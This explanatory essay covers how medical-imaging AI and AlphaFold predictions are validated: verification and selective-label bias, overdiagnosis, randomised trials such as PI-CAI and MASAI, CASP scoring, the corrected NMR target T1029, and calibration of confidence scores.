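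The AI system was developed on 9,207 examinations and tested on 1,000 others. The researchers also recruited 62 radiologists from 20 countries to read 400 of the test examinations. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* gives the AI system's AUC as 0.91 and the radiologists' as 0.86. The system found 6.8% more significant cancers at the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%. It raised about half as many false alarms at their sensitivity of 89.4% (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024, *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*).

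The system did less well against the reports that radiologists had written in routine practice for all 1,000 examinations. Those reports had a sensitivity of 96.1%. At the same sensitivity, the system's specificity was 68.9%, compared with the radiologists' 69.0%. However, The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* notes that the study did not establish that the system was no worse than the radiologists by more than a set margin (non-inferiority).

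The routine radiologists could consult colleagues and the patient's full history, which probably made them more accurate. Their reports had also helped to decide who had a biopsy, so verification bias may have inflated their 96.1%. The 62 recruited radiologists had no influence on who had a biopsy, so they are the fairer comparison in this respect, although they had less information than they would have had in their own hospitals.

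A biopsy can also miss cancer. In PROMIS, a British study by Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues (2017), 576 men had an MRI and then, regardless of the result, a thorough biopsy with samples taken every 5 millimetres. The standard biopsy of the time found only 48% of the clinically significant cancers that the thorough one revealed. Giving everyone the thorough biopsy removes verification bias, but few patients with a clear scan would agree to dozens of needles, and ethics committees would rarely approve it.

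### Selective labels

The same gaps in the records affect training. A model trained only on patients who had a biopsy has no outcomes for the patients doctors thought were safe. Past human decisions determine which outcomes are observed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It is hard to correct statistically because doctors often act on observations that they don't record. Two patients may look identical in the data, but the doctor tested only one because the other seemed well.

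In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Using medical records rather than images, they trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would reveal a blockage that needed treatment. They could check its predictions directly against the results of other tested patients. Tests on the patients with the lowest predicted risk rarely led to useful treatment, so doctors were testing too many low-risk patients.

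Untested patients had no test result to compare with the model's prediction, and doctors might have had good, unrecorded reasons for not testing some patients the model rated as high-risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what later happened to the untested patients. Many of those with high predicted risk had heart attacks or other serious events, or died, which suggests that the doctors had often been wrong not to test them.

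Emergency shifts provided a natural experiment, because doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others and patients do not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, which suggests that doctors had been wrong to leave such patients untested. This inference assumes that the shifts differed only in how much doctors tested. If the doctors who tested more were also better at treating heart attacks, some of the benefit could have come from their treatment.

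A similar comparison might work for mammograms where chance decides which radiologist reads an image, since some radiologists recall more women than others.

### Pancreatic cancer before diagnosis

Follow-up works better for pancreatic cancer than for most diseases, because the cancer rarely goes undetected for long. If a patient is well several years after a scan, they almost certainly did not have pancreatic cancer when it was taken. Researchers can therefore trust the labels of their healthy controls without biopsies.

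REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's model for scans that radiologists had read as normal, followed an earlier study from the same clinic, in which Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues (2022) used scans taken of 155 patients 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. Their best model had an AUC of 0.98 on a small test set, while radiologists averaged 0.66. REDMOD's published results are less impressive, at 73% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity, but they are probably a better guide to what such a model could do in practice.

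A later diagnosis does not show whether the model detected the tumour itself or changes, such as chronic inflammation, that make a tumour more likely. The difference matters to a doctor who, after a scan is flagged, has to decide whether to look for a tumour now or watch the patient more closely. Researchers could look for clues by checking whether the tumour later appeared in the region the model flagged.

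We also cannot learn from the archive whether an earlier warning would have helped, because the patients had been diagnosed before REDMOD analysed their scans and nobody acted on its answers. Surgeons can remove some pancreatic cancers if they are found early enough, so a warning more than a year ahead could be very valuable. But to act on it, doctors would first have to find a tumour that radiologists cannot see.

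### Cancers that would never have done harm

Many breast and prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and Adamson and Welch feared that AI would increase it. The patient gains nothing from the diagnosis, and treatment may do harm. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 15% of the cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years were overdiagnosed. This figure comes from a statistical model. Nobody can identify which women were overdiagnosed, because almost all the women with cancer had treatment and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

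Overdiagnosis makes scores on archived scans inconsistent. Suppose a model flags a harmless tumour. If the radiologist flagged it too, a biopsy found cancer and the model is credited with a correct detection. If the radiologist cleared the scan, the tumour was never diagnosed and the same answer counts as a false alarm. A model that finds many harmless tumours that radiologists miss will therefore appear to have low specificity on archived scans. If doctors start to biopsy whatever it flags, the same detections will be confirmed as cancers and the model will look excellent, although no patient is better off.

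PI-CAI reduced this problem by counting as positive only cancers of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, on a five-step scale of how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. Group 1 cancers, which are usually harmless, counted as negative. At the same sensitivity as the 62 radiologists, the AI system flagged 20% fewer group 1 cancers. This benefits patients, but a study that counted every detected cancer as a success would have scored it as a weakness. The grade is still a pathologist's judgement about tissue, however, and some group 2 cancers would never have done harm either.

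### When treatment changes the outcome

Researchers can avoid relying on the pathologist's judgement by training a model on whether the cancer later spread or killed the patient. But treatment affects those outcomes. If doctors treat the most aggressive-looking tumours most intensively, and the treatment works, few of those patients will die. A model trained on these outcomes could learn that aggressive-looking tumours are fairly safe.

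Randomised trials are useful here because chance decides who gets which treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) used such trials to try to predict which men having radiotherapy for prostate cancer would benefit from drugs that block testosterone. These drugs are often given with radiotherapy and lower the risk that the cancer will spread, but they don't help everyone and can cause hot flushes, loss of libido and weaker bones.

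A prostate cancer study used biopsy slides and clinical data from 5,727 men in five randomised trials. Its model was developed on four of the trials, with spread to distant parts of the body as the outcome, and was then left unchanged for testing on the fifth. In that trial, 1,594 men had received radiotherapy either alone or with four months of hormone therapy.

The model predicted that 543 of these men (34%) would benefit. Hormone therapy cut the risk of distant spread by about two-thirds in that group and made no significant difference in the other 1,051. A pathologist could not have supplied these labels, because nobody knows how to tell from a slide whether hormone therapy will help. Each man either had the drugs or did not, so no single patient's record contains the answer either, and the evidence comes from comparing groups.

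The result is convincing because the team tested a fixed model on a separate randomised trial. It is less certain that the men in the second group would gain nothing, because few of them had cancer that spread and the trial could have missed a small benefit.

Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later applied the approach to a different decision, whether men with high-risk cancer need 28 months of hormone therapy or four. They tested a new model on 1,192 men from another randomised trial. Longer treatment cut the risk of distant spread by about 45% in the two-thirds of men whom the model had marked as likely to benefit, and had no clear effect in the rest. This supports the general method but does not retest the 2023 model.

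### Waiting for the outcome

The men in Spratt's test trial joined between 1994 and 2001 and had a median follow-up of 14.9 years. Radiotherapy doses were lower then than they are now. Hormone therapy may add less to modern radiotherapy, so a model that correctly identified the men who benefited then could overstate how much it would help similar men today.

Archives let researchers study patients whose outcomes are already known, but the images are old. For *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, a team ran commercial software in 2022 and 2023 on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2018. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used more than a million mammograms in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*. That many images make estimates precise even for rare cancers, but the 2004 to 2018 mammograms all came from one model of machine. A hospital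 with newer equipment would still need to check that the software works on its own images, and it would have to wait years for the outcomes of patients it scans today.

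## Protein structures tested against experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories have been working out these shapes since the 1950s and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and those of related proteins. DeepMind trained it on structures from the archive, so the scientists who deposited them were in effect its annotators.

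Researchers can test a predicted structure much sooner than a prediction about a patient, because a laboratory may need only months to measure a protein's shape. If a prediction disagrees with the deposited structure, they can also check which of the two fits the raw measurements better. Gulshan and colleagues had no such evidence when their retinal algorithm disagreed with its panel of ophthalmologists.

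### From measurements to a structure

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal containing a huge number of copies of the protein and fire X-rays at it. The scattered rays form a pattern of spots. Each spot's brightness gives the strength of a scattered wave, but the detector cannot record the wave's phase, meaning where its peaks fall. Researchers need both strength and phase to calculate a map of electron density, which shows where the atoms are.

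One way to solve this "phase problem" is molecular replacement. Researchers take a structure they expect to be similar, find the position in which it best fits the spots, and use its phases to calculate a first map. They then build a chain of atoms into the map, recalculate the map, and adjust the chain until the two agree well.

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. Software combines the views from different angles into a three-dimensional map. If part of the map is blurred, the researcher has to judge where the chain runs. A typical mistake is a "register shift", in which the chain follows the right path but its amino acids are shifted along it by one or more positions.

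Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution. In a strong magnetic field, each atomic nucleus responds at a frequency, called its chemical shift, that depends on its surroundings. NOESY, another NMR measurement, produces a peak when two hydrogen atoms are within about 5 ångströms (Å) of each other. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Researchers have to decide which peaks are real and which pair of atoms produced each one, and several pairs may be possible. Software then searches for shapes that satisfy all the distances. It usually finds a set of similar shapes, called an ensemble.

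With all three methods, the deposited structure is somebody's interpretation of the measurements. It is generally a much better label than a doctor's reading of a photograph, but it can still be wrong.

### Predicting structures before they are public

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to publish soon, and the organisers release only the amino acid sequences. Research groups submit their predictions before the experimental structures are public, so they cannot have trained their models on the answers. This is harder to guarantee when researchers test a model on archived scans. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and the rules of CASP (2026) bar assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they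 judge.

The main score for a single protein, GDT_TS, measures how much of the predicted backbone lies close to the experimental one. Software superimposes the two structures and finds the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

AlphaFold2's median score in CASP14, the 2020 contest, was 92.4, according to Fowler and Williamson (2022), in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids predicted within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions. A prediction with 75%, 95%, 99.6% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 92.4. Only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in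 *AlphaFold two years on*, treat scores above 90 as close to experimental quality, which earlier methods had rarely reached.

GDT_TS ignores the side chains that stick out from the backbone and gives no extra credit for accuracy finer than 1 Å. It can also give a low score to a protein with several parts even when each part is predicted well. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* describes an RNA polymerase subunit for which AlphaFold2 predicted two parts well, with scores of 84 and 79, but got the link between them wrong, which set them at the wrong angle. If software superimposes one part of such a prediction on the experimental structure, the other part is out of place. CASP therefore scores some proteins in separate pieces.

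### Why the scores stopped rising

In CASP16 (2024), the scores for single proteins were almost the same as in 2022, although most groups had access to newer methods and some used AlphaFold3. Groups made fewer poor predictions, but their best ones hardly improved. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for most proteins the predictions probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 proteins or protein pieces, and 18 of those came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

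This explanation is plausible, but a plateau is weak evidence for it. Scores would also level off if most groups used the same technology and reached its limit, and most of the successful methods in CASP16 used some version of AlphaFold. GDT_TS also cannot measure an improvement from 0.9 Å to 0.4 Å.

Comparing two experiments on the same protein is more informative. *Crystal structure of domain of unknown function 507 (DUF507)* reports a protein crystallised in two forms, whose backbones differed by an average of 2.4 Å. AlphaFold's prediction was 1.2 Å from one form and 2.8 Å from the other, mostly because part of the protein had swung through 29°. No single predicted shape could have matched both crystals, so a low score against either would have been a poor measure of the prediction's quality.

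Predictions of complexes, in which several proteins bind together, could still improve. CASP scores them from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted contacts between proteins match the real ones. In CASP16, the median score of the best predictions for each target was about 0.8, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the experimental limit is higher. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, and that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of those.

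Structures of antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict. AlphaFold relies partly on evolutionary evidence, because two amino acids that touch tend to change together as a protein evolves. An antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history to provide that evidence.

Predictions of RNA structures were worse still. When no similar structure was known, almost all were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

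The organisers of CASP17, held in 2026, therefore concentrated on antibody complexes, RNA and other difficult targets. The results came out in late November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that EnsembleFold, a system from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, ranked first on single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes, which include antibodies bound to their targets. EnsembleFold generates candidate structures with several prediction engines and then selects among them. The supercomputer center announced the rankings without accuracy scores, so they show that the system did better than its rivals, but not whether predictions of antibody complexes have become reliable.

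### Target T1029: an error in the reference

Two of AlphaFold2's five lowest scores in CASP14 were for structures determined by NMR. The lower of the two was for T1029, a cyanobacterial protein of 125 amino acids. Fowler and Williamson report that the best prediction for it from any group scored 45. In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored only the well-defined parts of the protein and gave AlphaFold2 a score of 46 to 47 and the best group a score of 50.

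There were two obvious explanations. AlphaFold2 had been trained mostly on crystal structures, so it might be bad at predicting the shape of a protein in solution. Or the NMR structure might be wrong, although it had passed the usual checks. It was consistent with the distances derived from the NMR data, and the Protein Data Bank's validation report showed no serious problems.

Huang and colleagues re-examined the NOESY peaks using the DP score, which compares the short distances between hydrogen atoms in a structure with the list of observed peaks. A randomly coiled chain scores 0, the best fit the data allow scores 1, and accurate structures generally score above 0.60. The deposited models of T1029 scored only 0.19 to 0.27, and more than half of all the predictions in the contest fitted the laboratory's own data better.

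The deposited structure contained many short distances with no matching peaks. Movement in a protein can weaken peaks, but this was an unlikely explanation because T1029 was fairly rigid. The team therefore checked the peak list and found that the original researchers had kept only the peaks they could assign with little ambiguity, leaving out many that were visible in the measurements. Their distances came from this incomplete list, so a structure could match every distance and still have the wrong shape.

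Huang's team, which included two of the original researchers, picked the peaks again and recalculated the structure. They started from AlphaFold2's models when deciding which pair of atoms had produced each peak. The new structure closely resembled AlphaFold2's prediction, and the prediction's score rose from 46–47 to 89–90.

The table shows this result and those for the contest's other two NMR structures. The last two columns give the highest DP score for each.

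| Target | AlphaFold2's GDT_TS | Experimental structure's fit | Best prediction's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1055 | 89–90 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| T1027 | 66–67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| T1029, original structure | 46–47 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| T1029, recalculated structure | 89–90 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The new structure resembles AlphaFold2's partly because AlphaFold2 guided the analysis. The team also discarded some oddly shaped peaks that neither the old structure nor AlphaFold2's could explain, and dropped constraints on five amino acids where AlphaFold2's models strongly violated them.

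However, other evidence that the original structure was wrong does not depend on the recalculation. NMR can measure the directions of chemical bonds, and the original researchers had fitted their structure to such data. AlphaFold2 had not used these measurements, yet its models fitted them better than the original structure did for the one type of bond the team could compare, with an error score of 0.013 against 0.021. Fowler and Williamson also tested the structures against the protein's chemical shifts, and 51% of the predictions did better than the best model in the original ensemble.

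The team could not obtain a complete structure of MipA, a membrane protein, with the same procedure because crucial peaks were missing. So the analysis does not simply return the prediction it is given. The final version of T1029 also fitted the peaks slightly better than AlphaFold2's models, which suggests that the data corrected some details of the prediction.

The original researchers had used a computer model from an older method to guide their choice of peaks. Huang and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about using AlphaFold2 in the same way. If a prediction is wrong where the data are thin, its error could end up in the published structure. Later models might then train on that structure and would look accurate when researchers scored them against it.

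AlphaFold2 was wrong about the main shape of T1027, an enzyme that produces light in a marine animal, and researchers could establish this with the same test that had supported its prediction for T1029. AlphaFold2 packed a helix from the end of the chain into the protein's core, while the NMR structure had one from the beginning of the chain there. The NMR structure fitted the peaks much better. However, this protein moves a great deal, and a few peaks fitted only AlphaFold2's arrangement, so the protein may adopt that shape some of the time.

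### Nine hundred proteins checked against chemical shifts

Three proteins are too few to show how often a prediction is better than an experiment. Fowler and Williamson extended the comparison to 904 human proteins with both an NMR structure and a prediction in AlphaFold's public database. They used the program ANSURR, which tests whether a structure is stiff and flexible in the right places.

ANSURR estimates the flexibility of each part of the protein chain in two ways. One estimate comes from the chemical shifts of the backbone, which researchers measure before they work out a structure. The other comes from applying a mathematical theory of rigidity to the structure, accounting for features such as hydrogen bonds. The program then calculates how well the two estimates correlate along the chain and how far apart their values are. It converts each result to a percentile among the NMR structures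 in the Protein Data Bank and adds the two percentiles to give a score from 0 to 200.

AlphaFold2's score was at least 50 points higher than the average for the NMR ensemble in 273 cases, or 30%. The NMR ensemble was at least 50 points better in 22 cases, or 2%. In the other 609, the difference was less than 50 points.

AlphaFold2's average lead was 28 points, but it shrank to 2 when Fowler and Williamson compared each prediction with only the best model in the NMR ensemble. This comparison somewhat favors NMR, because they chose the best model using the same ANSURR scores. But it shows that the experiment had often produced a good structure along with several worse ones, and the experimenters had no reliable way to tell them apart.

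Most of AlphaFold2's advantage came from its more complete networks of hydrogen bonds. NMR structures tend to be too floppy, especially in the flat arrangements called beta sheets, where they often lack some of these bonds. The NMR structures did better mainly where AlphaFold2 missed or misplaced a regular element such as a helix, or where the laboratory had studied only a fragment of the protein. For example, AlphaFold2 predicted an unbroken helix in part of a human growth-factor receptor, but the chemical shifts showed a break in it.

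ANSURR measures flexibility, not the positions of atoms. A structure could have the right stiff and flexible regions but pack them together incorrectly, and it might still score well. A 50-point lead is also hard to translate into ångströms. The 30% and 2% figures are therefore good evidence about which method describes local structure better, but they do not mean that 30% of the NMR structures have the wrong shape.

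This was not a blind test either, because AlphaFold2 may have trained on crystal structures of many of the same proteins. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (Tejero, Huang and colleagues, 2022) has the same problem. It reports that predictions for six small proteins fitted NMR data about as well as the experimental structures did, or better. The program could not use the known structures when it made its predictions, but its training data ran to 2018 and probably included them. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a separate study of nine small proteins that were not in the training set. The predictions fitted the NMR data almost as well as the experimental structures did, and sometimes better, so memorised structures cannot fully explain the fit.

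### Using predictions to solve structures

Crystallographers can test a predicted protein structure by using it for molecular replacement, in which the prediction supplies the phases needed to calculate an electron density map. If the prediction is badly wrong, the map will usually be too poor to build a convincing structure from. An accurate prediction lets researchers solve a structure that would otherwise have required further experiments.

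*Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* reports an enzyme structure that researchers could not solve with models built from related proteins but solved fairly easily with one from AlphaFold2. The same paper describes a test by McCoy and colleagues, who tried molecular replacement with AlphaFold2's predictions for 34 CASP14 targets and solved 31 of the structures. AlphaFold2 had made those predictions before the experimental structures were public.

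Terwilliger and colleagues ran a larger test, summarised by Kovalevskiy and colleagues, on 215 recent crystal structures that the original researchers had solved using extra experiments to find the phases, presumably because molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold predictions worked for 208 of the structures. Automated refinement then produced a model that the team counted as high-quality in 87% of the cases, although this required only that half of the backbone positions be within 2 Å of the deposited structure.

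Predictions can also improve when researchers combine them with experimental measurements. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, software rebuilt each prediction to fit the experimental density map, returned the result to AlphaFold as a template and repeated the process. The median distance from the deposited structure fell from 1.0 to 0.7 Å for crystals and from 2.5 to 1.6 Å for cryo-EM.

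Some of these comparisons have exposed mistakes in experimental structures. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a deposited cryo-EM structure that appeared to have a register shift. A version rebuilt using an AlphaFold prediction agreed well with the map. In CASP16, the cryo-EM assessor compared the predictions and the experimental structures with the original maps and suggested possible improvements to three experimental structures. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the errors that predictions have helped correct in recent contests were minor, so T1029 seems to have been unusual.

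One team used AlphaFold's predictions to identify an unknown protein in a cryo-EM map of a bacterial machine that transports lipids. The team traced the protein's backbone and searched AlphaFold's database for a similar shape, which led them to a protein called LucB. They then confirmed in the laboratory that LucB stayed attached to the rest of the machine during purification. The match in shape could have been a coincidence, but this second experiment did not depend on AlphaFold or the map.

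### What the crystal maps showed about small errors

The strongest evidence against treating predictions as equal to experiments comes from a second study of the same 215 crystals by Terwilliger and colleagues. They compared the predictions both with the deposited structures and with electron-density maps from their automated refinement. To show how much difference to expect between two good experiments, they also examined structures of the same proteins in other crystal forms. Kovalevskiy and colleagues give these results:

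| Measure | AlphaFold prediction | Same protein in another crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone distance from the deposited structure | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains substantially different from the map | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the map | 7% | 2% |

In the parts where AlphaFold was most confident, its median distance from the deposited structure was 0.6 Å. This is less than half the length of a carbon–carbon bond and no larger than the typical difference between two crystal structures of the same protein. Half of these parts were further off, though, and some could have much larger errors. For many uses, the side chains matter more than the backbone. A drug usually has to fit among them, so a chemist who relied on a prediction could design a molecule for a pocket that doesn't have the predicted shape.

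The choice of crystals probably made AlphaFold look worse than it would on typical proteins, because the original researchers had found these structures hard to solve. But the refinement started from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias left in the maps would have made AlphaFold look better. Neither effect seems likely to explain a threefold difference in side-chain errors.

These results also qualify the explanation for the plateau in CASP. Measured in ångströms, AlphaFold2's predictions were further from the deposited structures than a second experimental structure would typically have been. Most of that gap is at or below 1 Å or in the side chains, where GDT_TS does not measure it well. So a second crystal structure of the protein would usually be a better guide to fine detail than a prediction.

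### Proteins that have no experimental structure

Most people use AlphaFold for proteins whose structures nobody has determined. Researchers can check some of these predictions by cross-linking. They use a chemical, often inside living cells, to tie together amino acids that are close to each other, then cut up the proteins and identify the tied pairs by their mass. If a predicted structure places a tied pair too far apart for the chemical to reach, the prediction conflicts with the experiment.

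Bartolec and colleagues tested AlphaFold predictions against cross-links from human cells. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that confident predictions satisfied 92% of the cross-links within proteins that had no experimental structure. Experimental structures of other proteins satisfied 89% to 99%. This is reassuring because the model could not have memorised the answers, and the proteins were in their natural setting instead of a crystal. But the test is coarse because a cross-link gives only an upper limit on a distance. It can reveal a badly folded prediction but not a side chain that points the wrong way.

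Researchers can also test a predicted structure by changing the protein. Gu and colleagues used a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes to predict how a protein called midnolin binds the proteins it sends for destruction. In the prediction, midnolin bound a particular strand in these proteins. When the team mutated or deleted that strand in several of them, midnolin no longer bound them. This supports the predicted point of contact but gives little information about the exact positions of the atoms.

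### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match an experimental structure. *Altered Stereostructures of the DNA-Binding Domains of Variant Mating Proteins* lists the confidence bands that AlphaFold's database uses: very high above 90, high from 70 to 90, low from 50 to 70, and very low below 50.

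The scores help predict error. In the crystal study, the median distance from the deposited structure was 0.6 Å where pLDDT was above 90 and 3.5 Å where it was below 70. Users can therefore decide which parts of a prediction to trust without having the experimental structure. General-purpose coding agents can now predict structures too, but Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that they are barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

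However, a low pLDDT can mean that a region has no fixed shape, rather than that the prediction is wrong. Many proteins have such regions, and AlphaFold's low scores are among the best available predictors of where they are. This may be why Fowler and Williamson found no correlation between a prediction's average pLDDT and its ANSURR score. A floppy region that is correctly predicted as unstructured can have a low pLDDT but a good ANSURR score. When Fowler and Williamson counted only the well-defined regions, the two scores were weakly correlated.

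pLDDT describes each part's immediate surroundings, so even a high score is not a reliable guide to whether two distant parts are at the right angle to each other. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for that, called predicted aligned error. Because pLDDT estimates agreement with experimental structures, a correct prediction with a high score will look overconfident if the experimental structure is wrong.

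For complexes, researchers often use another score, ipTM, which rates confidence in the predicted fit between proteins from 0 to 1. Many keep only predictions above a cut-off and assume that most of them are right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) tested whether ipTM justifies that assumption. A score is calibrated if it matches the proportion of predictions that are correct, so 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

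Researchers found that ipTM ranks predictions well but is not calibrated. CASP's partner contest for complexes has three standards of quality: acceptable, medium and high. For any given ipTM cut-off, fewer predictions meet the stricter standards, so a single score cannot be the probability of meeting each of them. People who read ipTM as a probability will overestimate how many of their selected structures are good, especially by the high standard.

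Sagadinov and colleagues corrected this by fitting a separate curve for each standard, which converts ipTM to the observed success rate. Each curve never falls as ipTM rises, so it preserves the order of the predictions apart from ties. The corrected scores closely matched the share of predictions that succeeded among 62,681 predictions for 1,257 antibody complexes that they had not used to fit the curves.

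The correction did not transfer well to other proteins. When the team fitted the curves to one general set of complexes and applied them to 304 complexes from AlphaFold's database, the corrected scores were worse than raw ipTM at the acceptable and medium standards. A correction based on only about 30 complexes with known structures from the new set reduced the calibration error at every standard. But experiments had already shown that all 304 complexes exist. A laboratory screening thousands of possible pairs would include many proteins that never bind to each other, and would also need examples of those to know how often a high score is wrong.

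## Prospective trials of screening with AI

The value of a screening model depends on what doctors do with its answers, which researchers cannot learn from archived scans. They have to screen new patients with the model's help and compare them with patients screened in the usual way. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, by contrast, whether or not anyone uses the prediction.

### How a trial copes with unknown diagnoses

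In a randomised trial, women are assigned at random to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 women have a tumour and the trial puts 50,000 women in each group. Each group will contain about 400 women with a tumour, although nobody knows who they are. If standard screening finds 290 tumours in one group and AI-supported screening finds 320 in the other, about 110 remain undetected in the first group and 80 in the second. Many of these will cause symptoms over the next two years. Researchers count the later diagnoses in both groups and expect fewer in the group with the better screening.

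Researchers never have to determine whether a particular woman with a clear mammogram had a tumour. Gaps in the records also matter less, because they should affect both groups about equally if follow-up is the same. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance. If researchers expect 400 tumours in a group, the actual number will typically be about 20 higher or lower.

Without randomisation, the groups may differ from the start. This could have happened in PRAIM, a German study described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, because a woman's group depended on whether a radiologist had used the software.

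### Why interval cancers are the better measure

Counting the cancers found is the quickest way to compare two kinds of screening, but software can raise that count through overdiagnosis, which helps no one. Interval cancers are found between screenings, usually because they cause symptoms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes them as typically more aggressive, so preventing them is more likely to benefit patients.

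A study of older software from 2006 and 2007 shows why detection counts can mislead. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that one reader using the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without it found 7.06. By that measure, the software could replace one of the two readers. But it increased recalls from 3.4% to 3.9%, and follow-up was too incomplete to show reliably how many cancers each method had missed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues conclude that using such software in screening could not be justified because of the extra false alarms and costs. They also note that three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

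Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. In earlier reviews cited by Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of these cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The others had subtler signs, were invisible, or had not yet started to grow.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It recruited women at four sites in south-west Sweden. The hospital's image system randomly assigned each completed mammogram to standard or AI-supported reading. Women could opt out, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did.

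In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and Transpara marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The team told the radiologists to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a radiologist always made the final decision.

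The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the better readers were unlikely to read mostly for one group.

Lång and colleagues reported a planned safety check in 2023, after 80,033 women had joined the trial. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. AI-supported screening found 244 cancers and standard screening found 203. The team did not measure the time saved, and a mammogram with AI marks may take longer to read than one without.

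*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The trial randomised 105,934 women and followed them for two years. The interval cancer counts in the first row come from Lund University.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
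|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What non-inferiority establishes

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

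MASAI mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The team set this margin at 20% more interval cancers, considering how much reading AI might save. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its target. An 18% increase would have meant about 17 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. Whether 44% less reading would justify that increase depends on a health service's priorities.

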